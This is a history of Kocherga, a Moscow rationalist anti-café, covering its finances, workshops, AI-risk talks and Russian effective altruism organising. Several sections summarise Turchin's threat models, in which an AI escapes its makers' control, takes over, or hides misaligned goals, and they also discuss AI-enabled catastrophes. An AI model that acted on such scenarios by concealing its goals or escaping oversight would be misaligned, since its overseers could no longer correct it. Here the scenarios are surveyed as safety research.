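# Kocherga in Moscow and its events on AI risk and effective altruism

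## What Kocherga was, from its opening to its closing

Kocherga was a club in Moscow that taught and practised methods of clear thinking and hosted talks on the dangers of artificial intelligence. Slava Matyukhin, a programmer, and Pion Gaibaryan, a philosophy graduate, opened it in September 2015. It was an anti-café, where visitors paid for their time there and got tea, biscuits and events free. The premises closed during the COVID pandemic, and some activities continued online. The project mostly ended after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when Matyukhin left Russia.

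Almost every figure about the club comes from its founders, and most come from Matyukhin's *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow* (2018). He wrote the post to ask for donations, so he had some reason to show the club as both thriving and short of money.

### The ideas it drew on

Kocherga belonged to the rationalist community, the people and local groups that grew up around LessWrong, an English-language forum on reasoning and AI risk that opened in 2009. The community's founding texts are the Sequences, a long series of essays by the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on common errors in thinking and what people can do about them. In an undated interview from the club's early period, HSE University's *Pion Gaybaryan on Philosophy and Success*, Gaibaryan divided rationality into two skills. Epistemic rationality means choosing good tools for learning about the world, and instrumental rationality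 means using that knowledge in real tasks. As an example of failure, she described someone who oversleeps two days in a row and concludes that getting up at seven is impossible.

Besides promoting better thinking, Yudkowsky hoped that readers who reasoned carefully would come to take AI risk seriously. He had already founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to work on that risk. The central problem is AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. People who came to LessWrong to read about cognitive biases therefore soon encountered arguments about machines more capable than their makers.

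Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. It began separately from LessWrong, among philosophers and charity evaluators, but the two shared many early members. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, brought them closer. If people not yet born matter, then an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, matters more than almost anything else, and many LessWrong readers thought AI was the largest such risk. Plenty of people learn to plan their week better without ever taking an interest in AI, so a busy rationality club is not in itself evidence of work on AI risk.

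### The Moscow group before 2015

In Moscow, the interest in AI came first, or at least at the same time. A LessWrong announcement, *Meetup* (2011), invited people to a building of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology on 2 July 2011 to talk about rationality and transhumanism, the idea of using technology to overcome the limits of human biology. A commenter who attended reported that about 15 people came, and considered the main result to be a connection between people interested in rationality and in "AI friendliness", an older name for much of what researchers now call alignment.

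Matyukhin names two of the organisers of those first years: Alexey Turchin, a Russian writer on existential risk, and a member who posted as Yuu. The group stayed small. An organiser counted eight to ten people at each meeting in the autumn of 2012. The early venues included a Subway restaurant.

Matyukhin joined in January 2013. He was working at Yandex, the Russian search company, at the time and could offer a room in its office. Two announcements fit his account. *Moscow* (2013) gave members a new address for the meeting of 19 January 2013, and *Moscow, Meet up* (2014) identified the same address as the Yandex office fourteen months later. *All of Slava Matyukhin's Comments + Replies*, a LessWrong page, includes his note on the first meetup he attended. Eight people came, and they discussed the planning fallacy (the habit of underestimating how long things take), a puzzle about personal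 identity, and how to bring up rationality at a dentists' conference.

Attendance then rose quickly. Matyukhin puts it at 30 to 40 people per meetup by the middle of 2014, and sometimes 50. The group met every two weeks for talks, debates and games, including Fallacymania, a game members had invented about logical fallacies. An announcement from the Yandex years, *Moscow*, listed a talk by Turchin on possible AI scenarios and, for the same afternoon, the first session of Gaibaryan's study group on logic.

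At the end of 2014 the group quarrelled and several key members left. Matyukhin gives no details. The quarrel also caused the group's first attempt at a workshop to fail. The workshop was modelled on those of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American organisation that teaches reasoning techniques over several days. The meetups never again drew 50 people at once, and Matyukhin responded by holding many more events.

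### Two founders and a basement

Pion Gaibaryan told HSE University that she and Matyukhin decided together, one evening over tea, to open Kocherga, because the LessWrong group met wherever it could and needed a home. Matyukhin also describes a joint decision, though he dates the first plans to late 2014. *Pion Gaibaryan*, a short biography from HSE University, credits her alone with opening it. She had taken a master's degree in philosophical anthropology at the university in 2015. She had also started a doctorate in education but given it up after falling ill, and she saw the café as what she had wanted to do after her studies anyway. She called it "a place for nerds to work on their own strange things".

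Anti-cafés were already familiar in Moscow when Kocherga opened. The Moscow Times' *Anti-Cafes Develop as Outlets for Youth* (2013) described how they had grown from plain cafés into spaces for craft classes, lectures and board games. One owner compared them to the Pioneers' Palaces, the Soviet youth clubs. Kocherga adopted the same business model but tried to attract different customers.

The founders rented a semi-basement under a block of flats by August 2015 and opened to the public the next month. The name means "fireplace poker" and refers to the story that Ludwig Wittgenstein waved one at Karl Popper one evening in Cambridge in 1946. The largest of the four rooms could squeeze in 30 to 40 people. The smallest had bright lamps for light therapy, since Gaibaryan knew that many of the regulars suffered from depression. She also described badges that visitors could use to show they did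 not want to be disturbed. The club had its own currency, the "yudcoin", a joke on Yudkowsky's name. Matyukhin explains that members first used yudcoins to bet against one another on their beliefs, after several attempts at a prediction market had fizzled, and that the coins later served as a loyalty discount.

### Visitors and money

By the summer of 2018, Kocherga charged 2.5 rubles (about four US cents) a minute, or $40 to $80 for a monthly pass. Matyukhin reported about 1,000 visits a month and 40 to 50 public events, with three to five people at the small ones and 20 to 30 at the large ones. The count of visits is probably the most reliable of these numbers, because staff opened and closed a bill for every visitor. The number of different people who visited is much less clear. Matyukhin could identify at least 150 a month from their club cards, but many visitors had no card, and some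 came only for a quiet desk.

The accounts in the same post give a monthly picture in US dollars:

| Item, mid-2018 | Per month |
|---|---|
| Rent | $3,500 |
| Wages (receptionists and one manager) | $1,700 |
| Matyukhin's living expenses | $1,000 |
| Taxes | about $900 |
| Tea, coffee, biscuits and other supplies | $800 |
| Repairs and purchases | about $500 |
| Cleaning | $300 |
| **Total costs** | **about $8,700** |
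| Income from visitors' time | $5,000–5,500 |
| Income from workshops and training | $1,500–3,500 |
| **Total income, as he gave it** | **$6,000–9,000** |

In most months the club lost between $1,000 and $3,000. Matyukhin covered the startup costs and most of the later losses from his savings, which came from a Yandex stock option worth between $50,000 and $100,000. A crowdfunding campaign in 2017 raised $7,000. He worked at Kocherga full time and drew no salary beyond the living expenses in the table.

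Gaibaryan had never expected to get rich from the café and called it an "anti-business". In her HSE University interview, when the price was still 2 rubles a minute, she put rent, wages and bills at about 300,000 rubles a month and thought that 50 visitors a day would cover them. In 2018 the club had about 33 visitors a day. At the exchange rate Matyukhin used, they paid slightly more than 300,000 rubles a month in total, which implies an average visit of a little over two hours at the full rate. But monthly costs had by then reached about 540,000 rubles, including Matyukhin's living expenses. Even with 50 visitors a day, staying as long and paying the same, the café would have depended on its workshops.

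Matyukhin thought all anti-cafés shared this difficulty. He estimated that an ordinary café earns about $10 an hour from each customer and an anti-café earns $2 to $2.50, while both compete for the same premises. Kocherga's lease ran for a year at a time, and the landlord wanted to sell. In August 2018 Matyukhin launched a page on Patreon, a site for regular donations, and wrote that $2,000 a month would make him confident of staying open. Readers pledged $20, $30 and $50 in the comments.

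He also had hopes for September, because Kocherga was the main place in Moscow to collect a Russian edition of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMoR), which volunteers had raised money to print. HPMoR is Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction, and it has drawn many readers to LessWrong. According to Matyukhin's *Kocherga's leaflet* (2019), 3,000 people collected about 5,000 copies, and each set came with a leaflet about the club, rationality and effective altruism. In the same post, from February 2019, he described Kocherga as still in financial trouble. Later that year it received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk and the long-term future.

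### The workshops

The original aim was to run rationality workshops, and the café was partly a means to that. Gaibaryan worked as a rational thinking coach from 2016. The founders built the course from published descriptions of CFAR's techniques and the research behind them. Matyukhin had not attended a CFAR workshop. When he got CFAR's handbook in the winter before his 2018 post, he found that it covered the same topics and contradicted nothing Kocherga taught.

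A standard workshop lasted two days, had 6 to 15 participants and cost 20,000 rubles, or $320, after Matyukhin doubled the price in 2018. He noticed no large drop in sales. One or two students attended each workshop free or at a large discount. Participants practised the premortem, which means imagining that a plan has failed and asking what went wrong, and learned to tie a new habit to a specific cue. They also studied expected utility, which weighs outcomes by their probability, and Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. None of the classes Matyukhin lists was about AI, existential risk or effective altruism.

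Matyukhin counted more than 150 graduates since 2016, not including company trainings and summer camps. His year-by-year list has fifteen workshops and three longer courses, so the total is plausible for groups of that size. The post doesn't measure what graduates did differently afterwards. Matyukhin mentioned a CFAR study of how its participants fared over time, but he was still planning similar research at Kocherga. He hoped to train 300 to 500 people a year and to open similar clubs in other Russian cities.

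### Why the programme stayed narrow

According to Matyukhin, a typical anti-café fills its week with board games, film nights and poetry. Kocherga turned down art classes, poetry evenings and yoga unless a known member of the community wanted to run them. It kept a shelf of board games but held no general games nights. For a long time it had no video game consoles, but by 2018 it had two.

People told him dozens of times that this was a mistake, and that events on music, history or public speaking would bring in more visitors and might save the club. He agreed about the visitors, but worried that each popular event would make Kocherga a little more like every other anti-café, until the people he most wanted had no reason to choose it. So he set what LessWrong readers call a Schelling fence, a line fixed in advance to avoid giving way by small steps. He accepted that he would lose "some amount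 of potential visitors and income".

He never said how much, and nobody seems to have tried to measure it. He did not think the narrow programme was the main reason for the losses. Moscow was large, the club was not yet full, and he believed he could have built the community faster. The club also had simpler problems, such as poor air conditioning, which visitors noticed most on busy days.

Kocherga welcomed popular science and invited one or two outside speakers a week. HSE University's interview mentions the science writer Asya Kazantseva and the astrophysicist Sergei Popov. Matyukhin saw these talks as the first step by which strangers might become rationalists. The best-attended regular event in 2018 was also approachable. It was a weekly practice of Street Epistemology, a method of questioning people about how they came to their beliefs, and it drew about 20 people. *Moscow* (2016),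 an announcement from August of that year, noted that most members had found the meetups in ways other than through LessWrong, but that those who came through the forum tended to fit in very well.

### The closing

Matyukhin's only account of the end is an undated comment under his 2018 post. He was replying to a reader who remarked that the previous comment was six years old, so he must have written it in about 2024. He wrote that the club closed its physical space during COVID and continued online "in various forms" for two years. He left the country after the war in Ukraine started, and he described the project as "mostly dead since then". A few months before the comment, he and the others who remained had shut down the last chats and archived the website.

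One document, Kocherga's *Эссе с LessWrong* ("Essays from LessWrong"), supports the middle part of this history. It contains notes from a reading club's sessions, dated from 17 August 2020 to 28 February 2022, but does not show whether members met online. The last entry, from four days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, summarises a lecture on the book version of the Sequences. It ends with lines about building friendly AI and how naive it is to expect an AI to arrive and put everything in order.

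In 2018 Matyukhin had listed among the club's successes that it did not depend on any one person. Other people ran the Sunday meetups without his help, and members had started regular events of their own, but the business still depended on him. It was in his name, he was liable for its debts with everything he owned, and he had paid the rent from his savings. The club had already lost its premises because of the pandemic, so it is impossible to tell whether it could have survived his departure in a quieter year. In the same late comment, he wrote that he sometimes thought of writing a proper post-mortem but was not sure he ever would.

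## Talks on AI risk and the 2017 mini-conference

On 14 June 2015, three months before Kocherga opened, Alexey Turchin gave the Moscow LessWrong group a talk on how AI might turn out well or badly. It was the only lecture scheduled that day, because most people at the previous meetup had wanted fewer. *Moscow*, the organisers' announcement, described the talk's subject as a roadmap of possible AI scenarios, friendly and unfriendly. Turchin later posted *A map AGI failures modes and levels* on LessWrong, noting that he had first shown the map in public, in Russian, at a Moscow meetup that June. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.

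Turchin, born in 1973, writes on life extension and existential risk. He has worked since 2010 at Science for Life Extension, a foundation in Moscow, according to the Arch Mission Foundation's short biography, *Alexey Turchin*. He has translated Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom into Russian. In *Is SETI Downloading an AI an X-Risk?*, Turchin (2010) argued that listening for radio signals from aliens is more dangerous than sending them, because people might download an alien AI that would use the Earth to send out more copies of itself.

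Turchin's map sorts disasters by how far AI has developed. An AI might cause human extinction before it learns to improve itself, while it is escaping its makers' control, or after it has taken over the world and started to pursue its goals. In 2015 Turchin thought extinction before self-improvement was unlikely. He was more worried about goals that are harmless only on a small scale. A thousand paperclips are useful, but an AI that tried to make 10³⁰ of them would threaten everyone. He also suggested, crediting the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that an AI's goals might go wrong before it was clever enough to hide them, and that this warning would give people a short time to react. Most of the map came from Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Goertzel, so the audience largely heard a Russian survey of arguments published in English.

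The organisers scheduled Turchin to speak again soon after the meetups moved to Kocherga. He was to talk about global risks in general and show a roadmap of them, on the same afternoon as a talk on scientific method and a game of Fallacymania. The announcement is undated, but the talk was probably planned for autumn 2015, because the group was still meeting at Yandex on 19 July (*Regular Moscow meetup*, 2015) and was at Kocherga's address by late November (*Moscow meetup*, 2015). There is no confirmation that Turchin gave the talk.

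### An afternoon on near-term AI

The largest known AI event at Kocherga came two years later. *Mini-conference "Near-term AI safety"* was scheduled for Saturday 14 October 2017 in the club's main hall. According to the announcement, neural networks had made AI progress much faster over the previous five years, and if the trend continued, AI might come close to human level in five to ten years, with "a significant probability that this will lead to a global catastrophe".

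Sergey Shegurin was to open at three o'clock with a talk on whether anyone could create human-level AI within ten years. At four, Turchin would discuss the risks of AI before superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). At five, Jonathan Yan was to speak by Skype from Hong Kong on recent progress and why AGI was "nearer than you think". A discussion would follow at 5.40. Shegurin and Turchin would speak in Russian, but Yan's talk and the discussion were to be in English without translation. The club charged its usual rate, 450 rubles for three hours.

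The conference took place, and the organisers later published videos of all three talks, with slides in English. They did not publish an attendance figure, but Kocherga's largest room held at most 40 people, so the in-person audience must have been small. The organisers had also planned a live broadcast on Facebook.

Nobody on the programme was billed to argue that human-level AI was decades away, though many researchers thought so. The median estimate in a large 2016 survey, which Turchin himself used, was about 2061. The programme also had no talk on how to build AI safely. A lecture at HSE University, from the same period or a little later, came closer to that subject. HSE University's *It-lecture «IT- AI Safety»* names the speaker as Dmitry Krasheninnikov, a master's student in Amsterdam, who planned to end with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a machine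 has to learn a person's goals from what the person does.

### How AI could cause a catastrophe before superintelligence

Turchin had now spent an hour on the kind of disaster he had considered unlikely in 2015. The fullest account of his reasons is in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, an article he wrote with David Denkenberger, who works on how to feed people after global disasters. The article was under review at a journal in 2018. Turchin and Denkenberger define a catastrophe as human extinction or the end of civilisation. They complain that public debate jumps from lost jobs straight to a superintelligence that turns the world into paperclips, and they try to describe what could happen in between.

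They start with narrow AI, which is good at only one kind of task. It may still be better than any person at that task, such as finding flaws in software or writing emails that trick people into giving up their passwords. Methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not help here, because narrow AI depends mainly on the people who build and use it.

Cars, aircraft, factories and household robots increasingly run on connected computers, which a virus could reach. A virus with some AI in it could adapt to many types of hardware and persuade users to install it. Turchin and Denkenberger concede that a virus affecting only one kind of system would not cause extinction. Extinction would require many viruses striking at once, or a single one that worked on almost all computers and that somebody had designed to do as much damage as possible. If such viruses appeared gradually, antivirus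 companies might keep up.

Some of the article's scenarios involve weapons and could lead to disaster more quickly. Cheap drones that choose their own targets could set off an arms race and then an accidental war. Early-warning systems for nuclear attack leave only minutes for a decision, and computer errors have already brought the world close to nuclear war. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov helped prevent such a war. AI could also help terrorists develop biological weapons. Other scenarios are much slower, such as an automated economy in which people become less and less necessary until, after about a century, they resemble an endangered species.

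*Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (Turchin, 2021) gives a more general version of the argument. It treats killing everyone as a problem that takes a certain amount of intelligence to solve, which Turchin calls the computational complexity of omnicide. This amount falls as people invent more powerful tools, such as those for reading and synthesising DNA, while AI becomes more capable. The danger begins in the first year when the ability of the best AI matches or exceeds the difficulty of the problem. In this argument, the AI need not be superintelligent, improve itself or have bad intentions. A harmless program that answers questions would be enough if a reckless person asked it how to make a weapon.

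The idea is hard to use for prediction because nobody can measure C(t). Turchin mostly asks instead when AI will reach roughly human level, although the crossing could come well before or after that. He also acknowledges that a catastrophe may be possible for a long time without happening, as nuclear war has been for decades.

Another danger is human-level AI that cannot improve itself but might design weapons and plan strategy well enough to give its owner a decisive military advantage. If two states had such systems, they could end up at war even if each system obeyed its makers perfectly.

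Turchin then asks when this could start, and he thinks the median forecast is the wrong date to prepare for. He argues that an engineer needs to know the earliest time a bridge might collapse, because half of all collapses come before the median. Turchin therefore looks for the year by which the chance of dangerous AI reaches 10%, and he puts it before 2030. His evidence includes surveys of researchers, the growth of computing power and the improvement of neural networks.

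The weakest part is a set of curves that show history accelerating towards a "singularity", a point where change becomes almost infinitely fast. Panov's curve originally gave a date of about 2004, and Turchin had to update it with newer data to get a date in the 2020s. Korotayev compared several such curves and found that they converge on 2027–2029, but he concluded that the acceleration would end then and a global slowdown would begin.

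### The forecast nine years later

Turchin's own predicted dates also changed. In *Predictions of the Near-Term Global Catastrophic Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an undated draft from about 2018, he expected neural networks to reach roughly human-level performance in 2022–24. The journal *Futures* published the article in 2019 with a milder title and no precise dates, because reviewers feared that such predictions would encourage states to pursue AI. He restored the dates in the 2021 revision, but admitted that some of the earliest predictions, for 2021 and 2022, had clearly failed, and said the earliest time for dangerous AI was now closer to 2025.

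The conference organisers' forecast of near-human-level AI in five to ten years covers October 2022 to October 2027. They did not define "near-human level", which makes the forecast easy to defend. By late 2026 AI systems match experts in much of programming and mathematics, so the description fits in those fields. In *My AI Opinions*, the American blogger Scott Alexander sets a stricter test, which is whether AI is intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In 2026 he gave a 25% chance of that by 2027, so by his standard the forecast will probably turn out too early. Even so, the organisers came much closer than the survey median of 2061. Their warning of a global catastrophe is harder to judge because, although none has happened, they gave no probability.

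### AI in an ordinary week

An afternoon like this was rare at Kocherga. In *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*, Matyukhin gave the schedule of a typical week in 2018:

| Day | Events |
|---|---|
| Monday | Rationality practice on premortems; mathematics seminar on combinatorics |
| Tuesday | Street Epistemology |
| Wednesday | Talk on the Health&Help project; game night |
| Thursday | Nonviolent communication practice |
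| Friday | Sequences reading club |
| Saturday | Talk on cognitive reappraisal (changing how one feels about a situation by reinterpreting it) |
| Sunday | LessWrong meetup |

None of these nine events was about AI safety, and the "existential risk" Matyukhin mentions in the post is that the landlord might sell the premises. One week is a small sample, and outside speakers could have covered AI safety in other weeks. But Matyukhin chose this week to show LessWrong readers what Kocherga did, and many of them cared about AI risk, so he had good reason to include a regular AI event if there was one.

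The Sunday meetups sometimes came close to alignment research. Matyukhin's examples of topics include the Great Depression and "EDT vs CDT", a dispute about what makes a decision rational. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action that gives the most reason to expect good results, whether or not it would cause them, while causal decision theory (CDT) considers only the results the action would cause.

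Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem. A player can take only a closed box, or both the closed box and an open box with $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the player to take both. On the evidential view, taking only the closed box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. On the causal view, the money is already in place, so taking both always brings $1,000 more.

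People rarely meet such a predictor, but a computer program might, since others can read its code or run a copy of it. This is one reason MIRI studied decision theory. The organisers also announced a session on Yudkowsky's alternative, timeless decision theory, for January 2017.

The July 2015 meetup at Yandex had included a talk on Löb's theorem, a result in logic with a similar connection to AI. Roughly, a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. This is a problem for an AI building a successor with the same rules of reasoning, because the AI needs to be sure it can trust the successor's proofs. Turchin mentioned this obstacle in the post about his map. But people can enjoy both subjects as pure puzzles, and other meetups had less to do with AI. An announcement titled *Moscow* lists the topics for 28 August 2016 as rationalist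 culture, applied consequentialism and Stanovich, a psychologist who studies rationality. Another with the same title includes two approaches to probability among the topics for 9 October.

The Friday reading club was the most regular way to encounter AI risk at Kocherga. Matyukhin does not specify which essays the club read in 2018. Many of the Sequences are about evidence, bias and language, but others explain why it is hard to give a powerful machine a safe goal. In one, Yudkowsky imagines a device that grants wishes literally. Its owner wants his mother out of a burning building and asks for her to be far away from it, but forgets to say that she should be alive. The device blows up the building and throws her body clear. A club that read the whole series would meet this argument in several forms, and the notes from Kocherga's later sessions end with friendly AI.

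Kocherga does not seem to have had an alignment reading group. The regular AI safety meetups that Matyukhin knew of in 2018 were in Saint Petersburg. Moscow has since gained an AI safety hub, Monoid, whose chief executive, Meriton, also does independent research in the field.

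## Attempts to start an effective altruism group

Moscow's LessWrong group was discussing effective altruism before Kocherga opened. *Regular Moscow meetup*, the announcement for 2 August 2015, listed a talk on it at Yandex. *Moscow*, the announcement for 24 April 2016, listed "EA criticism" among the topics for a meetup at Kocherga.

The fullest account of these early efforts is an undated EA Forum post that Jason wrote after he and his partner Yulia talked with Matyukhin. Kocherga was already open by then, and Matyukhin was still the main person promoting EA in Russia, a role he no longer had by the summer of 2018. He had built a website, effectivealtruism.ru, and was coordinating a Russian translation of the EA Handbook, a collection of introductory essays. He also maintained EA pages on Facebook and the Russian social network VK. The EA talks and discussions he hosted at Kocherga usually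 drew five to ten people, while the club's Street Epistemology practice drew about 20 in 2018.

Volunteers finished translating only parts of the handbook, and some members doubted that they should translate it at all. They worried that newcomers would pick up a simplified version of EA that would be hard to correct later.

### The giving games

Matyukhin and others reached far more people at booths, where they ran giving games. In a giving game, the organiser donates a small sum and each participant decides which charity receives it. The booth version takes a minute or two. Someone explains that charities differ greatly in how much good they do with the same money, describes two of them, and asks the visitor to choose.

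In the first game, according to Jason, 68 people each had 100 rubles (about $1.50) to allocate, or slightly over $100 in total. The second game ran for two days at the Moscow Geek Picnic, a popular-science festival, and 501 people took part. More than 300 joined the third, at the Saint Petersburg Geek Picnic. If the organisers again gave everyone 100 rubles, they donated about $1,200 across the two festivals.

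Matyukhin knew of only a few people who had begun to attend regularly or had committed themselves to the ideas through any of his efforts, including the games. The format explains much of this. If the Moscow booth was open for eight hours a day, it handled a visitor every two minutes. Two minutes is enough to show that charities differ, but not to explain how to compare them or why someone might change careers as a result. Visitors had also come for a festival and could leave without giving up any money or time.

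Groups elsewhere use booth games to collect email addresses so that they can invite people to something longer. They don't expect the games themselves to change anyone's habits. Jason does not mention any such follow-up in Russia. Even if only one in fifty of the Moscow players had come to an EA evening at Kocherga, the ten newcomers would have doubled the usual audience.

### The team of 2016

Matyukhin described the first attempt at a proper group in a comment under *Rationalist Community Hub in Moscow*. There were a few EA meetups in 2016, but the introductory talks soon went stale, so five or six people formed a core team and set up an online task board. They then found it hard to agree on what the tasks were.

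Some of them believed AI safety was the only cause that mattered. They mostly wanted to study mathematics and computer science, discuss utilitarianism (the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being), and eventually move abroad to work at MIRI or somewhere similar. Others replied that nobody had to be a "hardcore rationalist" to do something worthwhile. They thought the group should perhaps work on local causes, or at least not discourage people who wanted to.

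Both positions had a basis in effective altruism. If causes differ enormously in importance, and AI might end human history, a group that treats every cause as equally good has stopped making the comparison that defines the movement. But a group that tells newcomers the only serious cause requires advanced mathematics and emigration will lose nearly all of them. Supporters of local causes needed public events and Russian partners, while the AI safety members needed textbooks and a few people to study with, and would leave Moscow if their plan succeeded. In the same post, Matyukhin mentioned people relocating to the United States as one way Kocherga might be helping the wider community, though he admitted this was hard to measure.

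The team did well for a while and then, in his words, "fizzled out due to the lack of time, shared vision and organizational capacity". Several attempts to restart it had failed by 2018. He thought it lacked one enthusiastic person with managerial skills and about ten hours a week to spare. He couldn't be that person because he was already doing three or four jobs at Kocherga. But he wondered whether he was underestimating how much money could help, since he had little experience hiring people for such work.

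A reader suggested the much easier option of holding only dinners, as the EA group in Sydney had done for a long time, and starting each with a two- or three-minute explanation of EA. That would have saved time, but the team would still have had to decide what to suggest to guests who wanted to do more.

### Was Russia the problem?

Jason and Matyukhin also discussed why EA might spread more slowly in Russia than in the West. Jason described the possible reasons as "educated guesses", and nobody seems to have tested them.

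Several of the guesses were about money. EA groups at the time emphasized earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. A software engineer at a large Russian company might take home $20,000 a year, so donating a tenth would provide only $2,000. Tax relief on donations was worth little because income tax was only about 13%. Russians also seemed to put relatives in need before charities, and Russian charities before foreign ones, although Jason added that people in the West might not be so different. Other Russians he spoke to said that many people associated charities with fraud.

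Finding members was also hard. In the West, EA had at first spread largely through universities, but Russian universities were not centres of student activism. Activist groups in general were less popular in Russia, perhaps partly because of the government, and it was hard to advertise events to the people who might enjoy them. The most speculative explanation was that Western groups could compare a pledge to give 10% of one's income to the Christian tithe, a habit that Soviet atheism would have weakened in Russia.

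One commenter thought the financial barriers mattered less than they seemed. 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that gives career advice, had argued that only a small proportion of people should earn to give in the long term. Russians could instead do research, advocacy or direct work, some of which might be easier in Russia. One of the organisers, presumably Matyukhin, conceded that they had "overemphasized earning-to-give" so far. The commenter's argument about salaries is convincing, but it makes universities more important, because students are the most able to choose a different career.

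Another commenter, who had studied Soviet civic life, proposed linking EA to "going to the people", the movement of the 1870s in which educated young Russians went to live among the peasants. Matyukhin disagreed. He thought EA suited the intelligentsia much better than the peasants and wanted its core to stay strong. He had kept Kocherga's programme narrow for a similar reason. The festival booths, where anyone could play, do not fit that policy well.

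### A leaflet inside a novel

In 2018 Kocherga had a better chance to reach likely recruits, because 3,000 people came there to collect HPMoR, a novel about a boy who applies the scientific method to magic. According to Matyukhin's *Kocherga’s leaflet*, most of them knew little about LessWrong or EA beyond that book. Matyukhin designed the folded leaflet that came with each set.

The leaflet was written for people who enjoy finding hidden jokes. The capital letters in its list of Kocherga's activities spelled "cthulhu fhtagn", a chant from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. The leaflet also had a graph of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who know little about a subject to overrate their ability.

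This was a more promising way to introduce EA than a festival booth, because the readers already liked Yudkowsky's writing, had to come to Kocherga anyway, and could read the leaflet at home. Matyukhin reported that the reaction was "quite positive", but he did not count how many readers came back for events, whether about EA or anything else.

### Saint Petersburg and EA Russia

By the summer of 2018, Alexey Ivanov in Saint Petersburg had taken over the lead. Matyukhin praised Ivanov's work and wrote that he took care of the online resources and organised introductory EA talks and AI safety meetups.

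Shortly before an AI safety summer school in Prague in August 2018, a representative of the Russian EA society interviewed Ash Vardanian at a LessWrong meetup at ITMO University. Vardanian was a programmer who was building fast software for machine learning. When the interviewer asked whether he had read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on AI risk, he answered that he hardly read any fiction. He was going to the summer school mainly because it fitted in with another trip.

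Vardanian was not afraid of an AI that would enslave everyone. He argued that if it were much cleverer than people, guessing its plans would be as hopeless as a worm trying to understand human thoughts, so there was no point in discussing it. This is a weak reason for calm, since not knowing what a powerful system will do is also a reason to be careful about building it. He worried more that states, religions and companies would use weaker AI to gain power, and that programmers were releasing models they did not understand. He compared these programmers to an intern allowed to play with all the buttons at a nuclear power plant.

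Ivanov was also part of a new national group, EA Russia. In October 2018 it had five to seven committed organisers in Moscow and Saint Petersburg, according to its *Plans and Goals*, about as many as the team that had collapsed two years earlier. They had translated the 80,000 Hours career book, and they had the email addresses of 2,000 people who had downloaded it and 1,500 followers on VK. Matyukhin stressed in February 2019 that this team was separate from Kocherga, and he held back from reapplying for one grant partly because the two might compete for the same money.

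The organisers had mostly given up on mass outreach. They believed a small group of deeply involved people could do more than hundreds who knew EA only superficially. They planned to replace weekly lectures and social media with weekend retreats and individual conversations. Translation was no longer a priority. They were working on the second edition of the EA Handbook only because a semi-professional translator had volunteered and would otherwise have had nothing to do in the movement.

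Much of the plan reads like an answer to the problems of 2016:

| Difficulty | What EA Russia planned in 2018 |
|---|---|
| Some members cared only about AI safety | Keep AI safety partly separate from EA, since it would probably dominate discussion in Moscow |
| Others wanted local causes | Work with Friends, a Saint Petersburg foundation, on evaluating charities and finding neglected Russian problems |
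| Low salaries | Look for talented students instead of donors, and ask professional poker players to give |
| Little student activism | Tour universities with introductory lectures |
| No shared direction | Hold retreats for the organisers and write a strategy |

EA Russia also saw some advantages to working in Russia. Strong science students were concentrated in a few places, higher education was free, and Russia was one of the few countries where a person could work on nuclear security. The organisers hoped low academic wages would make it easier to steer researchers towards EA topics. But Russia's laws on non-governmental organisations had led them to operate as a business, so they paid 13% tax on EA grants.

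For AI safety, the organisers wanted to approach computer scientists and mathematicians with technical problems and leave existential risk for later private conversations. They thought Russian researchers, unlike some Western ones, had not yet publicly dismissed the subject and would find it easier to take up if nobody had first presented it as philosophy. Misha, one of the organisers, planned to give safety talks at a Yandex seminar, teach at mathematics camps and start a weekly reading group in Moscow, at a leading AI institution rather than at Kocherga.

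The schedule included a weekly EA discussion in Saint Petersburg and a monthly introductory lecture at a university. Moscow was a possible location for an EA weekend in spring or summer 2019, and the organisers hoped to hold a larger conference that autumn. There is no published report that either event took place or that the Moscow reading group ever met.

### Books for olympiad winners, and what remained

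EA Russia also wanted to give HPMoR to the winners of school science olympiads. The organisers had collected about 650 winners' email addresses and had spoken agreements to give books to the medallists at international mathematics competitions in Kyiv in 2019 and Saint Petersburg in 2020. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) recommended $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to do this. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which had the final decision, did not approve the grant.

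Many olympiad winners got *HPMoR* anyway. Its Russian crowdfunding campaign had paid for 21,000 copies, of which 11,000 went to backers. In *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, the organiser who had them printed asked how to use the rest, and said 400 had already gone to olympiad winners within a few weeks. About 250 of those winners also asked for and received *Human Compatible*, a book on AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

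By January 2025 there were about 1,500 winners to contact, including more than 60 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. But *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* describes almost the same lack of follow-up as after the giving games. The only follow-up had been an email about a fellowship for school pupils, which a couple of them went on to win. Everyone in the Russian-speaking EA community was busy with other things.

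The Russian-speaking EA community now exists mainly online, with a Telegram chat, a Discord server and participants from Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Armenia, among other places. Effective Altruism Armenia consists mostly of Russian expatriates and is looking for Armenian speakers to take over. Sasha Berezhnoi, a co-founder of EA Russia, moved to New York and runs EA Anywhere, an online group for people without a local group.

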